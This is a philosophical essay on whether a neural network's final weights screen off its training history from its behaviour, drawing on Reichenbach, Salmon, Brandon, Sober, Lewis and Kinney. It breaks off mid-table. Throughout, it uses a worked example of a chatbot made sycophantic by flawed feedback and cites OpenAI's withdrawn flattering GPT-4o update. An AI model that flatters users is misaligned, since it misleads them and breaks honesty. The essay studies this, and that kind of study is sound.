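# Does a Later State Make Its Causes Irrelevant? Evidence, Explanation and the Training History of Neural Networks

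## Screening off, and the difference between evidence and explanation

In probability theory and the philosophy of science, a state *screens off* an earlier event from a later one when anyone who knows the state can ignore the earlier event in predicting the later one. HIV infection is a standard example, used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997). Unprotected sex causes AIDS only by causing the infection, so among people who already carry the virus, those who caught it through sex should be no more likely to develop AIDS than those who caught it some other way. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach named the relation in *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. Philosophers still disagree about what screening off means for explanation, including whether the origin of the infection belongs in an account of why the patient fell ill when it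 doesn't help predict the illness.

The same question is unusually clear for artificial neural networks, because their intermediate state is a list of numbers in a file.

### From training to behaviour

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and the large language models behind chatbots have billions of them. Engineers do not choose the weights by hand. Training begins with random values. The program produces an output for an example, a scoring rule grades it, and gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would improve the grade. After enough repetitions the weights produce useful outputs, mostly by means that the engineers do not know. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025)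 describes networks as grown rather than built.

The grades can come from several sources, including users' reactions. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, starts with a network that has already learned to continue text and then fine-tunes it on a broad set of ideal responses, according to a description by the company that Willison (2025) quotes on his blog. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered people excessively, and soon withdrew it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI lists several changes that may together have caused the flattery, including a new reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

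A network's *training history* consists of its training data, the order in which they were presented, the reward signals, the settings, and the random seed (the number from which the computer derives its random choices). When training stops, the weights no longer change. To respond to a user, the computer runs the same code each time on the final weights and the user's text, and draws a random number to choose among the likely next words. The training data play no part in this computation, so the network would behave exactly as before if somebody erased every record of the training.

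So the causal order is a chain with three links:

H (training history) → W (final weights) → B (behaviour)

### Reichenbach's definition

Write P(B | W) for the probability of B given W. Then W screens off H from B when

P(B | W, H) = P(B | W)

although H taken alone does change the probability of B. The added clause matters, since without it the weights would "screen off" the price of tea.

The definition needs to specify whether the equation must hold for one particular value of W or for all of them. Glymour, in *As Time Goes By*, finds Reichenbach's notation ambiguous on this point. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2021), in *Screening off generalized*, write the definition with two equations, one for the case where the intermediate fact obtains and one for the case where it does not. They show what goes wrong when only the first equation holds, using the example of Queen Victoria's son Leopold,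 who had haemophilia, his daughter Alice, who carried the gene, and her son Rupert, who had the disease. If Alice is a carrier, the chance that a son of hers has haemophilia is one half, whether or not Leopold had it. If we know only that she is not a carrier, she either has two healthy copies of the gene or has the disease herself, and Leopold's condition determines which. With a haemophiliac father she cannot have two healthy copies, so her son is certain to be ill, and with a healthy father she cannot be ill, so her son is certain to be well. Leopold's condition is therefore screened off when Alice is a carrier, but not when we know only that she isn't. Describing Alice more finely, as normal, carrier or haemophiliac, solves the problem, because each of the three descriptions screens off Leopold's condition completely.

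The most detailed description of W for a neural network is the complete list of its weights. If the input and code stay the same, this list fixes the probability of every output, so the equation holds for any value of W. A coarse label such as "weights of a flattering type" screens off the history only if the networks under that label are all alike in the respects that matter, and an example that uses the label has to stipulate this.

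### An example with numbers

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on human feedback (all figures here are invented). The feedback is either flawed, because the raters reward compliments, or clean, with probability 0.5 each. The final weights are of a flattering type with probability 0.9 after flawed feedback and 0.2 after clean feedback. These probabilities are not 1 and 0 because the weights also depend on the rest of the training history, including the random seed. A model with weights of the flattering type flatters a given user with probability 0.8, and any other model does so with probability 0.1, regardless of how the weights came about.

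The probability of flattery after flawed feedback is the sum of the probabilities of the two ways it can happen: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. After clean feedback it is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. Knowing the history therefore helps a great deal in predicting flattery when nothing else is known, but it doesn't help at all once the weights are known to be of the flattering type, because the probability is then 0.8 after either kind of feedback.

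The weights are also evidence about the feedback used in training. Flawed feedback and weights of the flattering type occur together in 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 of all cases, and clean feedback and such weights occur together in 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Finding these weights therefore raises the probability of flawed feedback from 0.5 to 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82.

| What one knows | Probability of flattery | Probability that the feedback was flawed |
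|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.485 | 0.5 |
| Flawed feedback | 0.73 | 1 |
| Clean feedback | 0.24 | 0 |
| Flattering type of weights | 0.8 | 0.82 |
| Flattering type of weights, flawed feedback | 0.8 | 1 |
| Flattering type of weights, clean feedback | 0.8 | 0 |
| Other type of weights | 0.1 | 0.11 |

We can check this with a formula that Atkinson and Peijnenburg derive from Reichenbach's algebra. Under screening off, the difference that the remote cause makes to the effect equals the difference it makes to the intermediate state, times the difference that state makes to the effect. Here 0.73 − 0.24 = 0.49, and (0.9 − 0.2) × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Influence shrinks along a chain because each factor is at most 1, but it doesn't disappear unless a factor is zero. Flawed feedback therefore does make flattery more likely, through its effect on the weights.

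Reichenbach wanted more from screening off than this. He hoped to define what it is for one event to lie *causally between* two others without assuming beforehand which way causes run. On his definition, W lies between H and B if three conditions hold:

- 1 > P(B | W) > P(B | H) > P(B) > 0
- 1 > P(H | W) > P(H | B) > P(H) > 0
- P(B | W, H) = P(B | W)

The chain from flawed feedback through flattering weights to flattery meets the conditions, since 0.8 > 0.73 > 0.485 in one direction, 0.82 > 0.75 > 0.5 in the other, and the last condition holds by stipulation. But the inequalities are too strict, because they exclude intermediate causes that make the effect less probable. Salmon, in *Probabilistic Causality*, reports Deborah Rosen's example of a golfer whose ball hits a branch and drops into the hole for a birdie. Hitting the branch makes a birdie less probable than it was at the tee, but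 the branch still lies causally between the stroke and the hole. The same problem arises without a freak event. In one of Salmon's games, a player tosses a four-sided die and then draws a card, hoping for red. The overall chance of red is 10/16, but a player who throws a 4 must draw from a poor deck, where the chance is 1/4. If the player draws red anyway, they have won "the hard way", but the poor deck was still a link in the causal chain.

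The chatbot can also flatter a user by an unlikely route. Occasionally, training on flawed feedback produces weights of the other type, and the model still flatters a user. Those weights produced the compliment, although the probability of flattery is much lower given those weights (0.1) than given flawed feedback alone (0.73). Only the equation, P(B | W, H) = P(B | W), still holds in such cases, and most later work has kept it and dropped the inequalities.

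### The Markov condition and side routes

The modern descendant of Reichenbach's idea is the *causal Markov condition*. In plain words: once one knows the direct causes of a thing, nothing else bears on its probability except its own effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* has the formal versions. For the chain H → W → B the condition lets one multiply along the arrows,

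P(H, W, B) = P(H) × P(W | H) × P(B | W),

so that flawed feedback, flattering weights and flattery occur together in 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36 of cases.

Screening off is not a law of logic. Judea Pearl and Thomas Verma proved that it holds when the influences left out of the model are independent of one another. Nancy Cartwright has argued that it can fail for fundamentally random processes. In her example, a factory yields a useful chemical 80 per cent of the time and a pollutant on exactly the same occasions, so knowing that the process ran does not make the two products independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) recounts Clark Glymour's answer that nobody has found such a factory. Cartwright's worry has little force for a running network, which is ordinary arithmetic plus a random draw. The serious threat to screening off here comes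 from causes of the output that are neither in the weights nor independent of the training.

Training history can affect a model's behavior through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every user's message. Suppose that half of the developers who discover that their feedback was flawed add a line against flattery, that no one adds it after clean feedback, and that the line cuts the rate of flattery for flattering weights from 0.8 to 0.4. Of two models with flattering weights, the one with clean feedback flatters with probability 0.8, and the one with flawed feedback flatters with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. Even with the weights known, history again helps predict flattery, but flawed feedback is now a sign of less flattery rather than more. A search tool or an output filter that the developer chose because of the history would have a similar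 effect.

The weights screen off the training history from the behaviour as long as there is no *side route*, meaning a path other than through the weights by which the history affects the behaviour or shares a cause with it. Shared causes are easy to overlook. For example, a company that wants an agreeable product may pick raters who like compliments and also write a gushing system prompt. Neither decision causes the other, but both come from the company's preference, so someone who knows the weights but not the prompt could still learn something about the model's behaviour from the choice of raters.

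In principle, one can close a side route simply by treating the prompt and the tools as known. The system prompt is part of the input, so given the weights and the whole input, the training history again provides no further evidence about the output.

It can be hard to tell whether a real prompt is a side route around the weights. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would refine both its core training techniques and its system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. A prompt is a side route if engineers write it because of what they learned about a training run, but not, or not obviously, if they write it because of how the model talks. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a reward signal that favoured mentions of goblins. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, employees testing the model immediately noticed its tendency to mention goblins,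 and OpenAI added an instruction against it. That path runs from training to weights to observed talk to prompt, so the weights still screen off the history. To the extent that the engineers also acted on what they knew about the reward signal, the history had a second path that bypassed the weights.

### Observing and intervening

All the probabilities so far describe what to expect after *finding* that a variable has a certain value. Pearl's notation do(X = x) means that somebody *makes* X equal x by an *intervention*, a change to X from outside that affects other things only through X. An intervention removes the arrows into X and keeps the arrows out of it.

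The barometer is the standard example. A drop in the mercury is evidence that a storm is coming, because low air pressure causes both. Pushing the mercury down by hand does not affect the weather.

In the chatbot case, the probability of flattery is 0.8 whether someone finds weights of the flattering type or installs them by copying a file, so P(B | do(W = flattering)) is also 0.8. Finding the weights raises the probability that the feedback was flawed from 0.5 to 0.82, but installing them leaves it at 0.5, because the installer has overridden whatever the training had produced. Intervening on the feedback gives the same probabilities of flattery as observing it, 0.73 for do(H = flawed) and 0.24 for do(H = clean), since nothing in the example influences the feedback.

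As the last pair of numbers shows, changing the feedback changes the rate of flattery threefold, so the feedback is a cause even though it is screened off. Reichenbach allowed for this. When he tested whether an apparent cause was spurious, he looked only for screening events that occur before the candidate or at the same time, because intermediate links often screen off a real remote cause. The barometer reading fails his test because the air pressure, which comes first, screens it off from the storm, while flawed feedback passes because what screens it off comes later. The equation P(B | W, H) = P(B | W) has the same form in both cases, so it can't by itself show whether H is a cause of B or only a symptom of a cause.

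### Three questions

People who say that the weights make the training history irrelevant may have any of three questions in mind, and the answers differ.

Whether H helps to predict B depends on what else one knows. Learning H raises the probability of flattery from 0.485 to 0.73 for somebody who knows nothing about the weights, but doesn't change it for somebody who already knows the weights' type.

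In the example, the weights W do reveal something about the history H, raising the probability that the feedback was flawed to 0.82. Screening off does not prevent this, because the equation constrains the probability of the behaviour given the weights, not the probability of the history given the weights. Even one flattering reply raises the probability that the feedback was flawed to 0.365 / 0.485, or about 0.75.

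*Does H explain B?* Here the numbers stop short.

The first two questions concern *evidential relevance*. One fact is evidentially relevant to another when learning the first should change the probability one gives to the second. The last question concerns *explanatory relevance*, which a fact has when it belongs in an answer to why something happened. A fact can clearly be evidence for something without explaining it. A falling barometer is evidence for a storm but does not explain it, and a compliment on Tuesday is evidence about last year's raters but is no part of why they rated as they did. Whenever C raises the probability of E, E also raises the probability of C, so evidence runs both ways along a causal chain, whereas explanation, on most accounts, runs only from earlier to later.

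It is contested whether a fact can explain something when, given what one already knows, it is no evidence for it. Some philosophers have tied explanation so closely to statistical relevance that a screened-off factor explains nothing. But screening off alone does not show that a factor is explanatorily irrelevant. A quick argument that it does would be that W does everything H does and more, so H is irrelevant. The same argument would make the weights irrelevant when H is the *complete* history, with every example, every setting and the random seed. On hardware that repeats its arithmetic exactly, the complete history always ends in the same weights, so someone who has it learns nothing further about the behaviour from the weights, and H screens off W. Nobody believes that the weights are then irrelevant. Reichenbach saw that the screening-off equation holds trivially in a neighbouring case,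 where the intermediate event makes the earlier one certain, and he put "1 >" at the front of his inequalities to rule such cases out. Anyone who wants to conclude that a screened-off factor is explanatorily irrelevant needs a further premise, perhaps about time or about closeness to the effect.

Perfect prediction can also leave a why-question unanswered. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers know a network's weights exactly and can compute its output for any input, but still do not understand it. They take an explanation to be an answer to a why-question, and they compare a prediction without an explanation to the word of an oracle. They are interested in mechanisms inside the network, so for them a good answer to "why did it flatter her?" would describe the computation. A product manager at OpenAI who asked the same question about GPT-4o in the spring of 2025 might well have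 wanted to hear about thumbs-up clicks. The equation P(B | W, H) = P(B | W) is true whichever answer is better.

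## The view that a screened-off cause explains nothing more

The equation P(B | W, H) = P(B | W) concerns prediction. Concluding from it that the training explains nothing once the weights are given requires a premise about explanation. Salmon defended a sufficient one in *Statistical Explanation* (1970). On his account, explaining an event means assembling the factors that change its probability, leaving out any factor that makes no difference once the others are given.

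### Salmon's model

Salmon was arguing against Carl Hempel, who held that an explanation is an argument showing that the event was to be expected. But some arguments meet Hempel's conditions and explain nothing. For example, John Jones regularly took his wife's birth control pills last year, and every man who regularly takes them avoids pregnancy, so he did not become pregnant. Similarly, somebody cast a dissolving spell on a sample of salt, and all salt under such a spell dissolves in water, so the sample dissolved in water. The premises are true and the conclusions follow, but men don't become pregnant and salt dissolves in water with or without the pills and the spell.

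Salmon therefore put relevance in the place of expectation. He took every why-question about a single event to have the form "why does this member of class A have the property B?" The class A is the *reference class*, the group of cases from which the question starts. One builds the answer in steps:

1. Find the rate of B in the whole reference class.
2. Look for a property that divides the class into parts with different rates of B, and divide it.
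3. Continue until no further property would change the rate within any part. Such a part is *homogeneous*. Properties that one could detect only by first checking for B do not count.
4. Merge any parts that have the same rate, because whatever separated them makes no difference to B.
5. State the rate in each remaining part, and say which part the case in question belongs to.

For Salmon, an explanation need not make the event probable. In one of his examples, two biased pennies are tossed equally often, one landing heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. Suppose the penny that rarely lands heads does so. Learning which penny it was lowers the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.1, but Salmon still counts identifying the penny as an explanation, because nothing else is relevant to the result.

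In the flattery example, the reference class is the replies of newly trained chatbots, 48.5 per cent of which flatter. Dividing the replies by feedback gives a flattery rate of 0.73 for flawed feedback and 0.24 for clean feedback. Dividing them by type of weights as well gives four parts but only two rates, 0.8 for flattering weights and 0.1 for the others, whatever the feedback. Step 4 then merges the four parts into two, which removes the division by feedback. This leaves only the division by type of weights and the fact that this reply came from flattering weights.

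Salmon's argument about hexed salt counts against keeping the feedback in the explanation as a harmless extra. If we sort substances into hexed salt and everything else, the second group mixes unhexed salt, which always dissolves, with sand, which never does. Sorting chatbots into those with flattering weights from flawed feedback and the rest has the same problem, because the rest includes both models that got flattering weights from clean feedback and models that hardly flatter at all.

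The rate of storms differs between days when a barometer drops suddenly and days when it doesn't, which looked like a counterexample to all this. But a barometer can malfunction, and Salmon suggests that graduate students might play a joke on its owner. Sorting days by a widespread fall in air pressure works better, and the barometer reading then makes no further difference to the rate of storms. The reverse doesn't hold, since someone who has seen only the barometer still learns something from the pressure. Under Salmon's *screening-off rule*, when screening off runs only one way, we discard the screened-off factor, which "no longer has explanatory value". He noted that he had dealt with the barometer without a separate concept of cause.

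The rule also excludes real causes from explanations. Salmon mentions explaining measles by the spots, by exposure to an infected person and by the presence of the virus, and treats these as the same sort of problem. Under the rule, the virus replaces both the spots and the exposure, even though exposure is a cause of the disease and not a symptom like the spots.

### What speaks for it

Salmon argues that once we have completed the five steps, we know every factor relevant to the event and exactly what odds to accept on it. He asks, "What more could one ask of an explanation?" This is a serious challenge for anyone who wants to add the training history, because whatever the history contributes, it can't improve a forecast.

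His measure of how much there is to explain supports the same point. For each case, it squares the difference between the overall rate and the rate in the part to which the case belongs. It then averages the squares over all cases and multiplies by 4, so that the result lies between 0 and 1. Dividing the chatbots by type of weights gives about 0.49, dividing them by feedback gives 0.24, and dividing them by both gives 0.49 again.

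Another argument for this view compares duplicate models. Suppose one developer produces a file of weights by training on flawed feedback, and another produces exactly the same file through an unlikely run on clean feedback. Given the same prompts, the two models flatter the same users at the same rate. If flawed feedback explains the first model's flattery, it seems odd that the second flatters just as much without it. I think this argument is weaker than it looks, because the duplicates show only that flattery can arise without flawed feedback, not that flawed feedback played no part in the first case. Similarly, if lightning burns down one house and an arsonist burns down another, leaving identical ashes, lightning still caused the first fire.

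### Brandon's comparison

Brandon (1982), in *The Levels of Selection*, brought screening off into evolutionary biology. Biologists were arguing about whether natural selection acts on genes, organisms or groups, and he thought they were treating two questions as one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, one question is about replicators, the things that get copied, such as genes. The other is about interactors, the things that meet the environment, such as individual deer. Brandon reserved the name "levels of selection" for the second question.

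He used screening off to answer it. An organism's phenotype (its body and behaviour) screens off its genotype (its genes) from its reproductive success. Imagine a moth whose wing colour affects how likely birds are to eat it. If two moths have equally dark wings, the genes behind the colour make no difference to their expected number of offspring. But an experimenter who paints a dark moth's wings pale lowers that number without changing its genes. So selection acts directly on the wings, and on the genes only through them.

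Brandon concluded from cases like this that when one event in a causal chain screens off an earlier one, the later event explains the effect better. He repeated this claim in his book *Adaptation and Environment* (1990). It is weaker than the screening-off rule, because the genotype still explains the moth's success, but less well than the phenotype does. By the same reasoning, the flawed feedback still explains the flattery, but less well than the weights do.

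One critic sympathetic to the project pointed out that phenotypes come later than genotypes. Later links in a chain tend to screen off earlier ones, so we would expect phenotypes to screen off genotypes whether or not the organism has a special place in selection. Similarly, the fact that a network's weights screen off the feedback shows that they lie between the feedback and the reply, which nobody doubted. To conclude that the weights explain the reply better, we need a reason to think that nearer causes explain better.

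Elliott Sober denied that there is any such general reason. In *Screening-Off and the Units of Selection* (1992), he took the pluralist position that near and remote causes can both explain an effect and that screening off does not rank them. In the case of the patient with AIDS, a doctor choosing a drug will cite the virus and a health official planning a campaign will cite unprotected sex, and neither explanation is inferior.

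Brandon, Antonovics and colleagues (1994) addressed Sober's criticisms on three issues in *Sober on Brandon on Screening-Off and the Levels of Selection*. Whatever one makes of the biology, the comparison has some merit, because influence shrinks along a chain and a near cause therefore usually makes a bigger difference than a remote one. Here the difference is 0.7 for the weights and 0.49 for the feedback. The near cause also still has its effect if somebody breaks the earlier link, as when a developer installs flattering weights by copying a file.

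A pluralist can grant that the weights are the stronger cause and the better predictor. The weaker cause may still be more useful to someone who wants to know what to change next time. Developers can rewrite their instructions to raters but cannot usefully rewrite billions of weights by hand, so the feedback is often the cause they are looking for. I find Sober more persuasive here, because "better" in Brandon's claim seems to have no meaning until we specify a purpose.

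Brandon had used screening off to reconstruct an argument by the biologists Ernst Mayr and Stephen Jay Gould that selection acts at the level of the organism. Hitchcock (1997), in *Screening-off and Visibility to Selection*, concluded that the reconstruction fails. If he is right, the claim about better explanations loses its main example, though this wouldn't refute it.

### A symptom with the same numbers

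The barometer is the most convincing case for the screening-off rule, because everybody agrees that it doesn't explain the storm. How much does this case support the verdict on remote causes?

Suppose that air pressure is low on 55 per cent of days. Storms come on 80 per cent of those days and on 10 per cent of the others. The barometer is unreliable, and falls on 9 in 11 low-pressure days and on 1 in 9 of the others. I chose these figures to match the chatbot example, with low pressure corresponding to flattering weights, the falling barometer to flawed feedback, and the storm to flattery.

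| | Storm, with the barometer as the screened-off factor | Flattery, with flawed feedback as the screened-off factor |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the effect overall | 0.485 | 0.485 |
| Given the screening state (low pressure, flattering weights) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Given that state and the screened-off factor | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Given only that the factor is present | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Given only that the factor is absent | 0.24 | 0.24 |
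| After somebody produces the factor by intervention | 0.485 | 0.73 |
| After somebody prevents it by intervention | 0.485 | 0.24 |

The first five rows agree, as does every other probability computable from observation alone. A chain H → W → B has the joint probability P(H) × P(W | H) × P(B | W). A fork in which W causes both H and B has P(W) × P(H | W) × P(B | W). P(H) × P(W | H) and P(W) × P(H | W) both equal the probability of H and W together, so any chain has a fork with exactly the same probabilities. For instance, a falling barometer, low pressure and a storm occur together in 0.55 × 9/11 × 0.8 = 0.36 of cases, the same share as flawed feedback, flattering weights and flattery.

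The barometer and the feedback differ only in the last two rows. A rule based only on observed probabilities can't take those rows into account, so it has to treat the two alike. The rule gives the right verdict on the barometer, but perhaps for the wrong reason. The barometer doesn't explain the storm because it doesn't cause it, and that reason doesn't apply to the feedback.

Salmon recognized that probabilities alone might not be enough, as one of his own examples shows. The leading man and leading lady of a theatre company both fall ill after eating the same spoiled meal, and the company cancels the performance. Intuitively, the meal explains the two illnesses and the cancellation doesn't. But the meal does not screen off the cancellation, because even for someone who knows about the meal, learning that the show is off makes it more likely that both actors fell ill. Salmon therefore turns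 to experiments. Suppose the company arranges substitutes so that the play goes on regardless, or cancels it whether or not anyone is ill. Then whether the play is cancelled no longer affects the probability that the actors are ill, but whether they ate the spoiled meal still does.

In *Distinctions That Make Differences to Chances*, a 2022 review of the book that reprints the paper, Shalizi notes that Salmon's formalism never includes this appeal to experiment. Salmon writes ordinary conditional probabilities where a modern author would write do(X = x). Shalizi says the natural repair is to put two cases in the same part of the partition when *intervening* to produce either would give the effect the same probability. He credits Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt with working this out, and adds that the causal partition is usually coarser than the observational one.

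The repaired model distinguishes the two examples because the feedback by itself divides the chatbots, while the barometer by itself never divides the days. The feedback stops making a difference only when we also fix the weights, since P(B | do(W), do(H)) = P(B | do(W)).

A defender of the view can accept the repair and still say that neither factor adds to the explanation in the end, the barometer because it is not a cause and the feedback because the weights now carry its influence. This position is consistent, but the barometer no longer supports the conclusion about feedback, so the defender needs an independent reason to fix the weights before asking whether the feedback explains anything. Salmon wrote that he would have serious misgivings about his account if nobody could analyse causation in statistical terms, and he later gave causes a place of their own in his theory of explanation.

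### Why stop at the weights?

Salmon observed that the events leading up to an effect very often form a series in which each one screens off those before it. This is awkward for anyone who wants to use the rule to favour the weights, because the weights are not the last item in the series.

When a language model answers a user, it passes the text through many layers of arithmetic, and the last layer produces a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. The code turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next word or fragment from them. Someone who knows the scores can ignore the weights when predicting the draw. If the feedback explains nothing because the weights screen it off, then by the same reasoning the weights explain nothing either, since the scores screen them off.

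We can add the final scores to the example. A user asks for a one-word verdict on her poem, and the scores either favour a compliment or don't. They favour one for 15 in 16 such requests with flattering weights, and for 1 in 16 with other weights. The probability of a compliment is 0.85 if the scores favour one and 0.05 if they don't. Overall, it is still 15/16 × 0.85 + 1/16 × 0.05 = 0.8 with flattering weights and 1/16 × 0.85 + 15/16 × 0.05 = 0.1 with other weights. Once the scores are known, the type of weights makes no further difference. On the measure of how much a division explains, the feedback gets 0.24, the weights 0.49 and the scores 0.64. The scores therefore explain more than the weights for the same reason that the weights explain more than the feedback.

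The cause this view selects is a poor explanation. "It called your poem brilliant because 'brilliant' had a high score" barely does more than restate what happened. The same problem arises for Brandon's phenotypes. If wing colour matters only because it affects whether the moth lives long enough to breed, then survival to breeding age screens off wing colour from the number of offspring. The view would then select survival over wing colour, the cause Brandon favours, even though survival is less interesting.

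One possible answer for a defender is that the screening-off rule applies only when the screening runs one way. The scores screen off the weights, but if we know every weight and the input, the scores follow by arithmetic and add no information about the reply. The weights and input therefore screen off the scores too, so the rule gives no verdict and the weights can still explain the reply. But the same argument protects a complete training history, seed included, because the complete history fixes the weights. The weights would then displace "the feedback was flawed" but not the full record of the training. The history would lose its explanatory value only when described incompletely, which is a strange result for a view on which history adds nothing to the explanation.

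Another answer is to accept the regress and say that each link explains only the next one. Flawed feedback explains the weights, the weights explain the scores, and the scores explain the reply. The feedback would not explain the reply. I don't see a contradiction in this, but it would also mean that the virus does not explain the patient's death if later lung failure screens it off. Hardly anybody whose work involves giving explanations, in medicine or elsewhere, would accept that.

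The most promising answer is to change the explanandum, the thing to be explained. Perhaps the weights are meant to explain why this model flatters four users in five, rather than why it gave one particular compliment. The scores for one request can't explain that tendency, because they change with every request while the weights stay the same. (One could combine the scores for all possible requests, but that would be little more than a description of the tendency itself.) The defender then has a principled reason to stop at the weights. But that reason depends on which question we ask rather than on the equation. We could equally well ask why several models, trained separately on the same kind of feedback, all turned out to flatter, and no single model's weights can explain that.

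Part of the view is still right, though. In the example without side routes, flawed feedback affects flattery only through the weights, so it would be a mistake to add the effect of training to the effect of the weights. It would be equally mistaken to expect a model with known weights to flatter more than those weights imply just because its developers were careless. That would be like measuring the air pressure accurately and then raising the forecast chance of a storm because the barometer had also fallen.

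## The view that causal history explains even when it adds no prediction

In Salmon's early theory, an explanation was complete once it gave every relevant factor and the right probabilities. One reply is that we can still ask how the event came about. On that view, flawed feedback helps explain the flattery because it produced the flattery, whether or not knowing this improves a forecast.

### Information about a causal history

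Lewis writes in *Causal Explanation* that "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history". His example is a car crash caused jointly by an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an oncoming car. Each of these had its own causes, and Lewis counts those as causes of the crash too, including the upbringing that made the driver reckless and the birth of the driver's grandmother, because anything that an event in the causal history depends on is also part of that history.

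Under this rule, the flawed feedback is part of the flattery's causal history, because the flattery depends on the type of weights, which depends on the feedback. Finding out what the weights are changes what we can still learn, but it doesn't change what caused what. Lewis gets this result by definition, though, so someone who thinks each link explains only the next one will reject the definition.

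Lewis also points out that if one set of conditions is enough to produce an event, there are usually other sufficient sets at later times, and perhaps at earlier ones. For a chatbot's reply, the final weights belong to one such set, the complete training history to an earlier one and the final scores to a later one. This weakens the argument from sufficiency, because the fact that a set is sufficient gives us no reason to call it *the* cause.

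If a user already knows that a model's weights are of a type that produces flattery, learning that its training feedback was flawed can't improve her forecast of its behavior, but it tells her something about how the flattery came about. This information isn't explanatory under the screening-off rule, but Lewis counts it as part of an explanation.

Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, developed the closely related idea of an *ideal explanatory text* for each event. For the outcome of a causal process, the text would describe every link in the network leading up to the event, the mechanisms at work, and the laws behind them. If time had no beginning, the text would be infinitely long. Nobody is expected to write it in full, but scientists would like to be able to fill in any part of it on request.

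On Railton's account, a remark explains an event to the extent that it reduces our uncertainty about the ideal text. "The Geiger counter is clicking because that rock contains uranium" gives one central fact but leaves out radioactive decay and how the counter works. Explanations therefore come in degrees. Railton admits that even "the ideal text has more than a hundred English words" would count, though at the very bottom of the scale. The ideal text for a flattering reply would include both the raters' preferences and the arithmetic the network performed on the user's message, so neither has to displace the other.

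### Why Salmon changed his mind

In his 1984 book *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World*, Salmon gave up the claim that statistical relevance explains by itself, because he had come to think that explanatory relevance is irreducibly causal. In the new theory, as Woodward describes it in *The Causal Mechanical Model of Explanation*, we first collect the statistical relations and then give a causal account of why they hold. The statistics are evidence for the causal account, and only the causal account explains. A meteorologist therefore has to explain the correlation between falling barometers and storms. The change makes sense because a barometer and a real cause can match in every observed probability.

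Hempel had said that explanations show that events fit into a network of laws. Salmon proposed instead that they show how events fit into a network of causes, and he tried to say what this network consists of.

Salmon's causal network consists of *causal processes* connected by *causal interactions*. A causal process can carry a mark. If a pitcher scuffs a baseball with sandpaper, the ball is still scuffed when it reaches the batter. A spot of light that a rotating laser sweeps across a distant wall can't carry a mark. If someone holds a filter in front of one section of the wall, the spot dims there but is bright again as soon as it moves on. Salmon calls the moving spot a *pseudo-process*. In a causal interaction, two processes meet and both leave changed, as when two cars collide and drive away with bent fenders. Two light beams that cross don't interact in this sense, because both continue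 unchanged.

On this theory, we explain why an event occurred by describing the processes and interactions in its past, and why it has the character it has by describing the mechanisms inside it. Neural networks seem to fit this account. If an engineer changes one number in a file of weights, later copies of the file carry the change. A training step is an interaction that changes the weights, so a chain of processes and interactions connects the raters' judgements to the reply. The arithmetic that produces the reply would be part of the description of the mechanism inside the event.

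### A measure that counts distance

None of this measures how much the history adds. Kinney tries to do so in *Causal History, Statistical Relevance, and Explanatory Power*, a paper from the 2022 meeting of the Philosophy of Science Association. He starts from a story by Benjamin Eva and Reuben Stern (2019). A girl, Ettie, misses a football match and asks her father why their team lost. He answers that they were losing by fifty points when the fourth quarter started. Ettie isn't satisfied and asks why they were so far behind. Her father tells her that the best player was injured in the opening minutes, and this answer satisfies her.

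The score is the better predictor, but the injury is further back. Kinney thinks that a good causal explanation should do well on both counts, and sets five conditions for a measure of explanatory power:

1. The measure is a number between −1 and 1. It depends only on the probability of the effect when someone brings about the cause by intervention, the overall probability of the effect, and how close the cause is to the effect.
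2. It is a ratio of two functions of these three quantities, both as simple as possible in a defined mathematical sense.
3. If bringing about the cause leaves the probability of the effect unchanged, the power is zero.
4. Among causes that raise the probability of the effect equally, the more distant explains better. Among causes that lower it equally, the more distant explains worse.
5. At a given distance, a cause explains better the more it raises the probability of the effect.

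He proves that any measure meeting the conditions has the form

power = (x − y) / (x + y + απ),

where x is the probability of the effect given the intervention, P(E | do(C)), and y is its overall probability, P(E). The proximity π is 0 for the most distant causes in the causal graph and approaches 1 for the nearest. To find it, we count the arrows on the shortest path from the cause to the effect, divide by the largest such count in the graph, and subtract the result from 1. If an explanation cites several causes, the farthest one sets π. The constant α is any positive number, and a larger α gives distance more weight.

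Condition 2 makes the numerator and denominator of the ratio weighted sums of x, y and π. Condition 3 reduces the numerator to a multiple of x − y. Kinney then requires the measure to approach 1 when a very distant cause makes an otherwise almost impossible effect certain, and −1 in the reverse case. This fixes the weights of x and y in the denominator and leaves only the weight of π open.

In his football example, the team loses with probability 0.8 if someone injures the player, 0.99 if someone puts the team far behind, and 0.3 overall. The graph has two arrows, from injury to score and from score to result, so π is 0 for the injury and 0.5 for the score. The injury's power is 0.5 / 1.1, or about 0.455, whatever α is. The score's power is 0.69 / (1.29 + 0.5α), which is about 0.53 when α is close to zero and falls as α grows. The two are equal at α = 0.456, and above that the injury explains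 the loss better, as Ettie thought.

The flattery example works the same way. Flawed feedback has x = 0.73, y = 0.485 and π = 0, so its power is 0.245 / 1.215, or about 0.20. Weights of the flattering type have x = 0.8 and π = 0.5, so their power is 0.315 / (1.285 + 0.5α). The feedback has more power than the weights when α exceeds about 0.55.

| Cited cause | Power at α = 0.2 | Power at α = 1 | Power at α = 2 |
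|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed feedback | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
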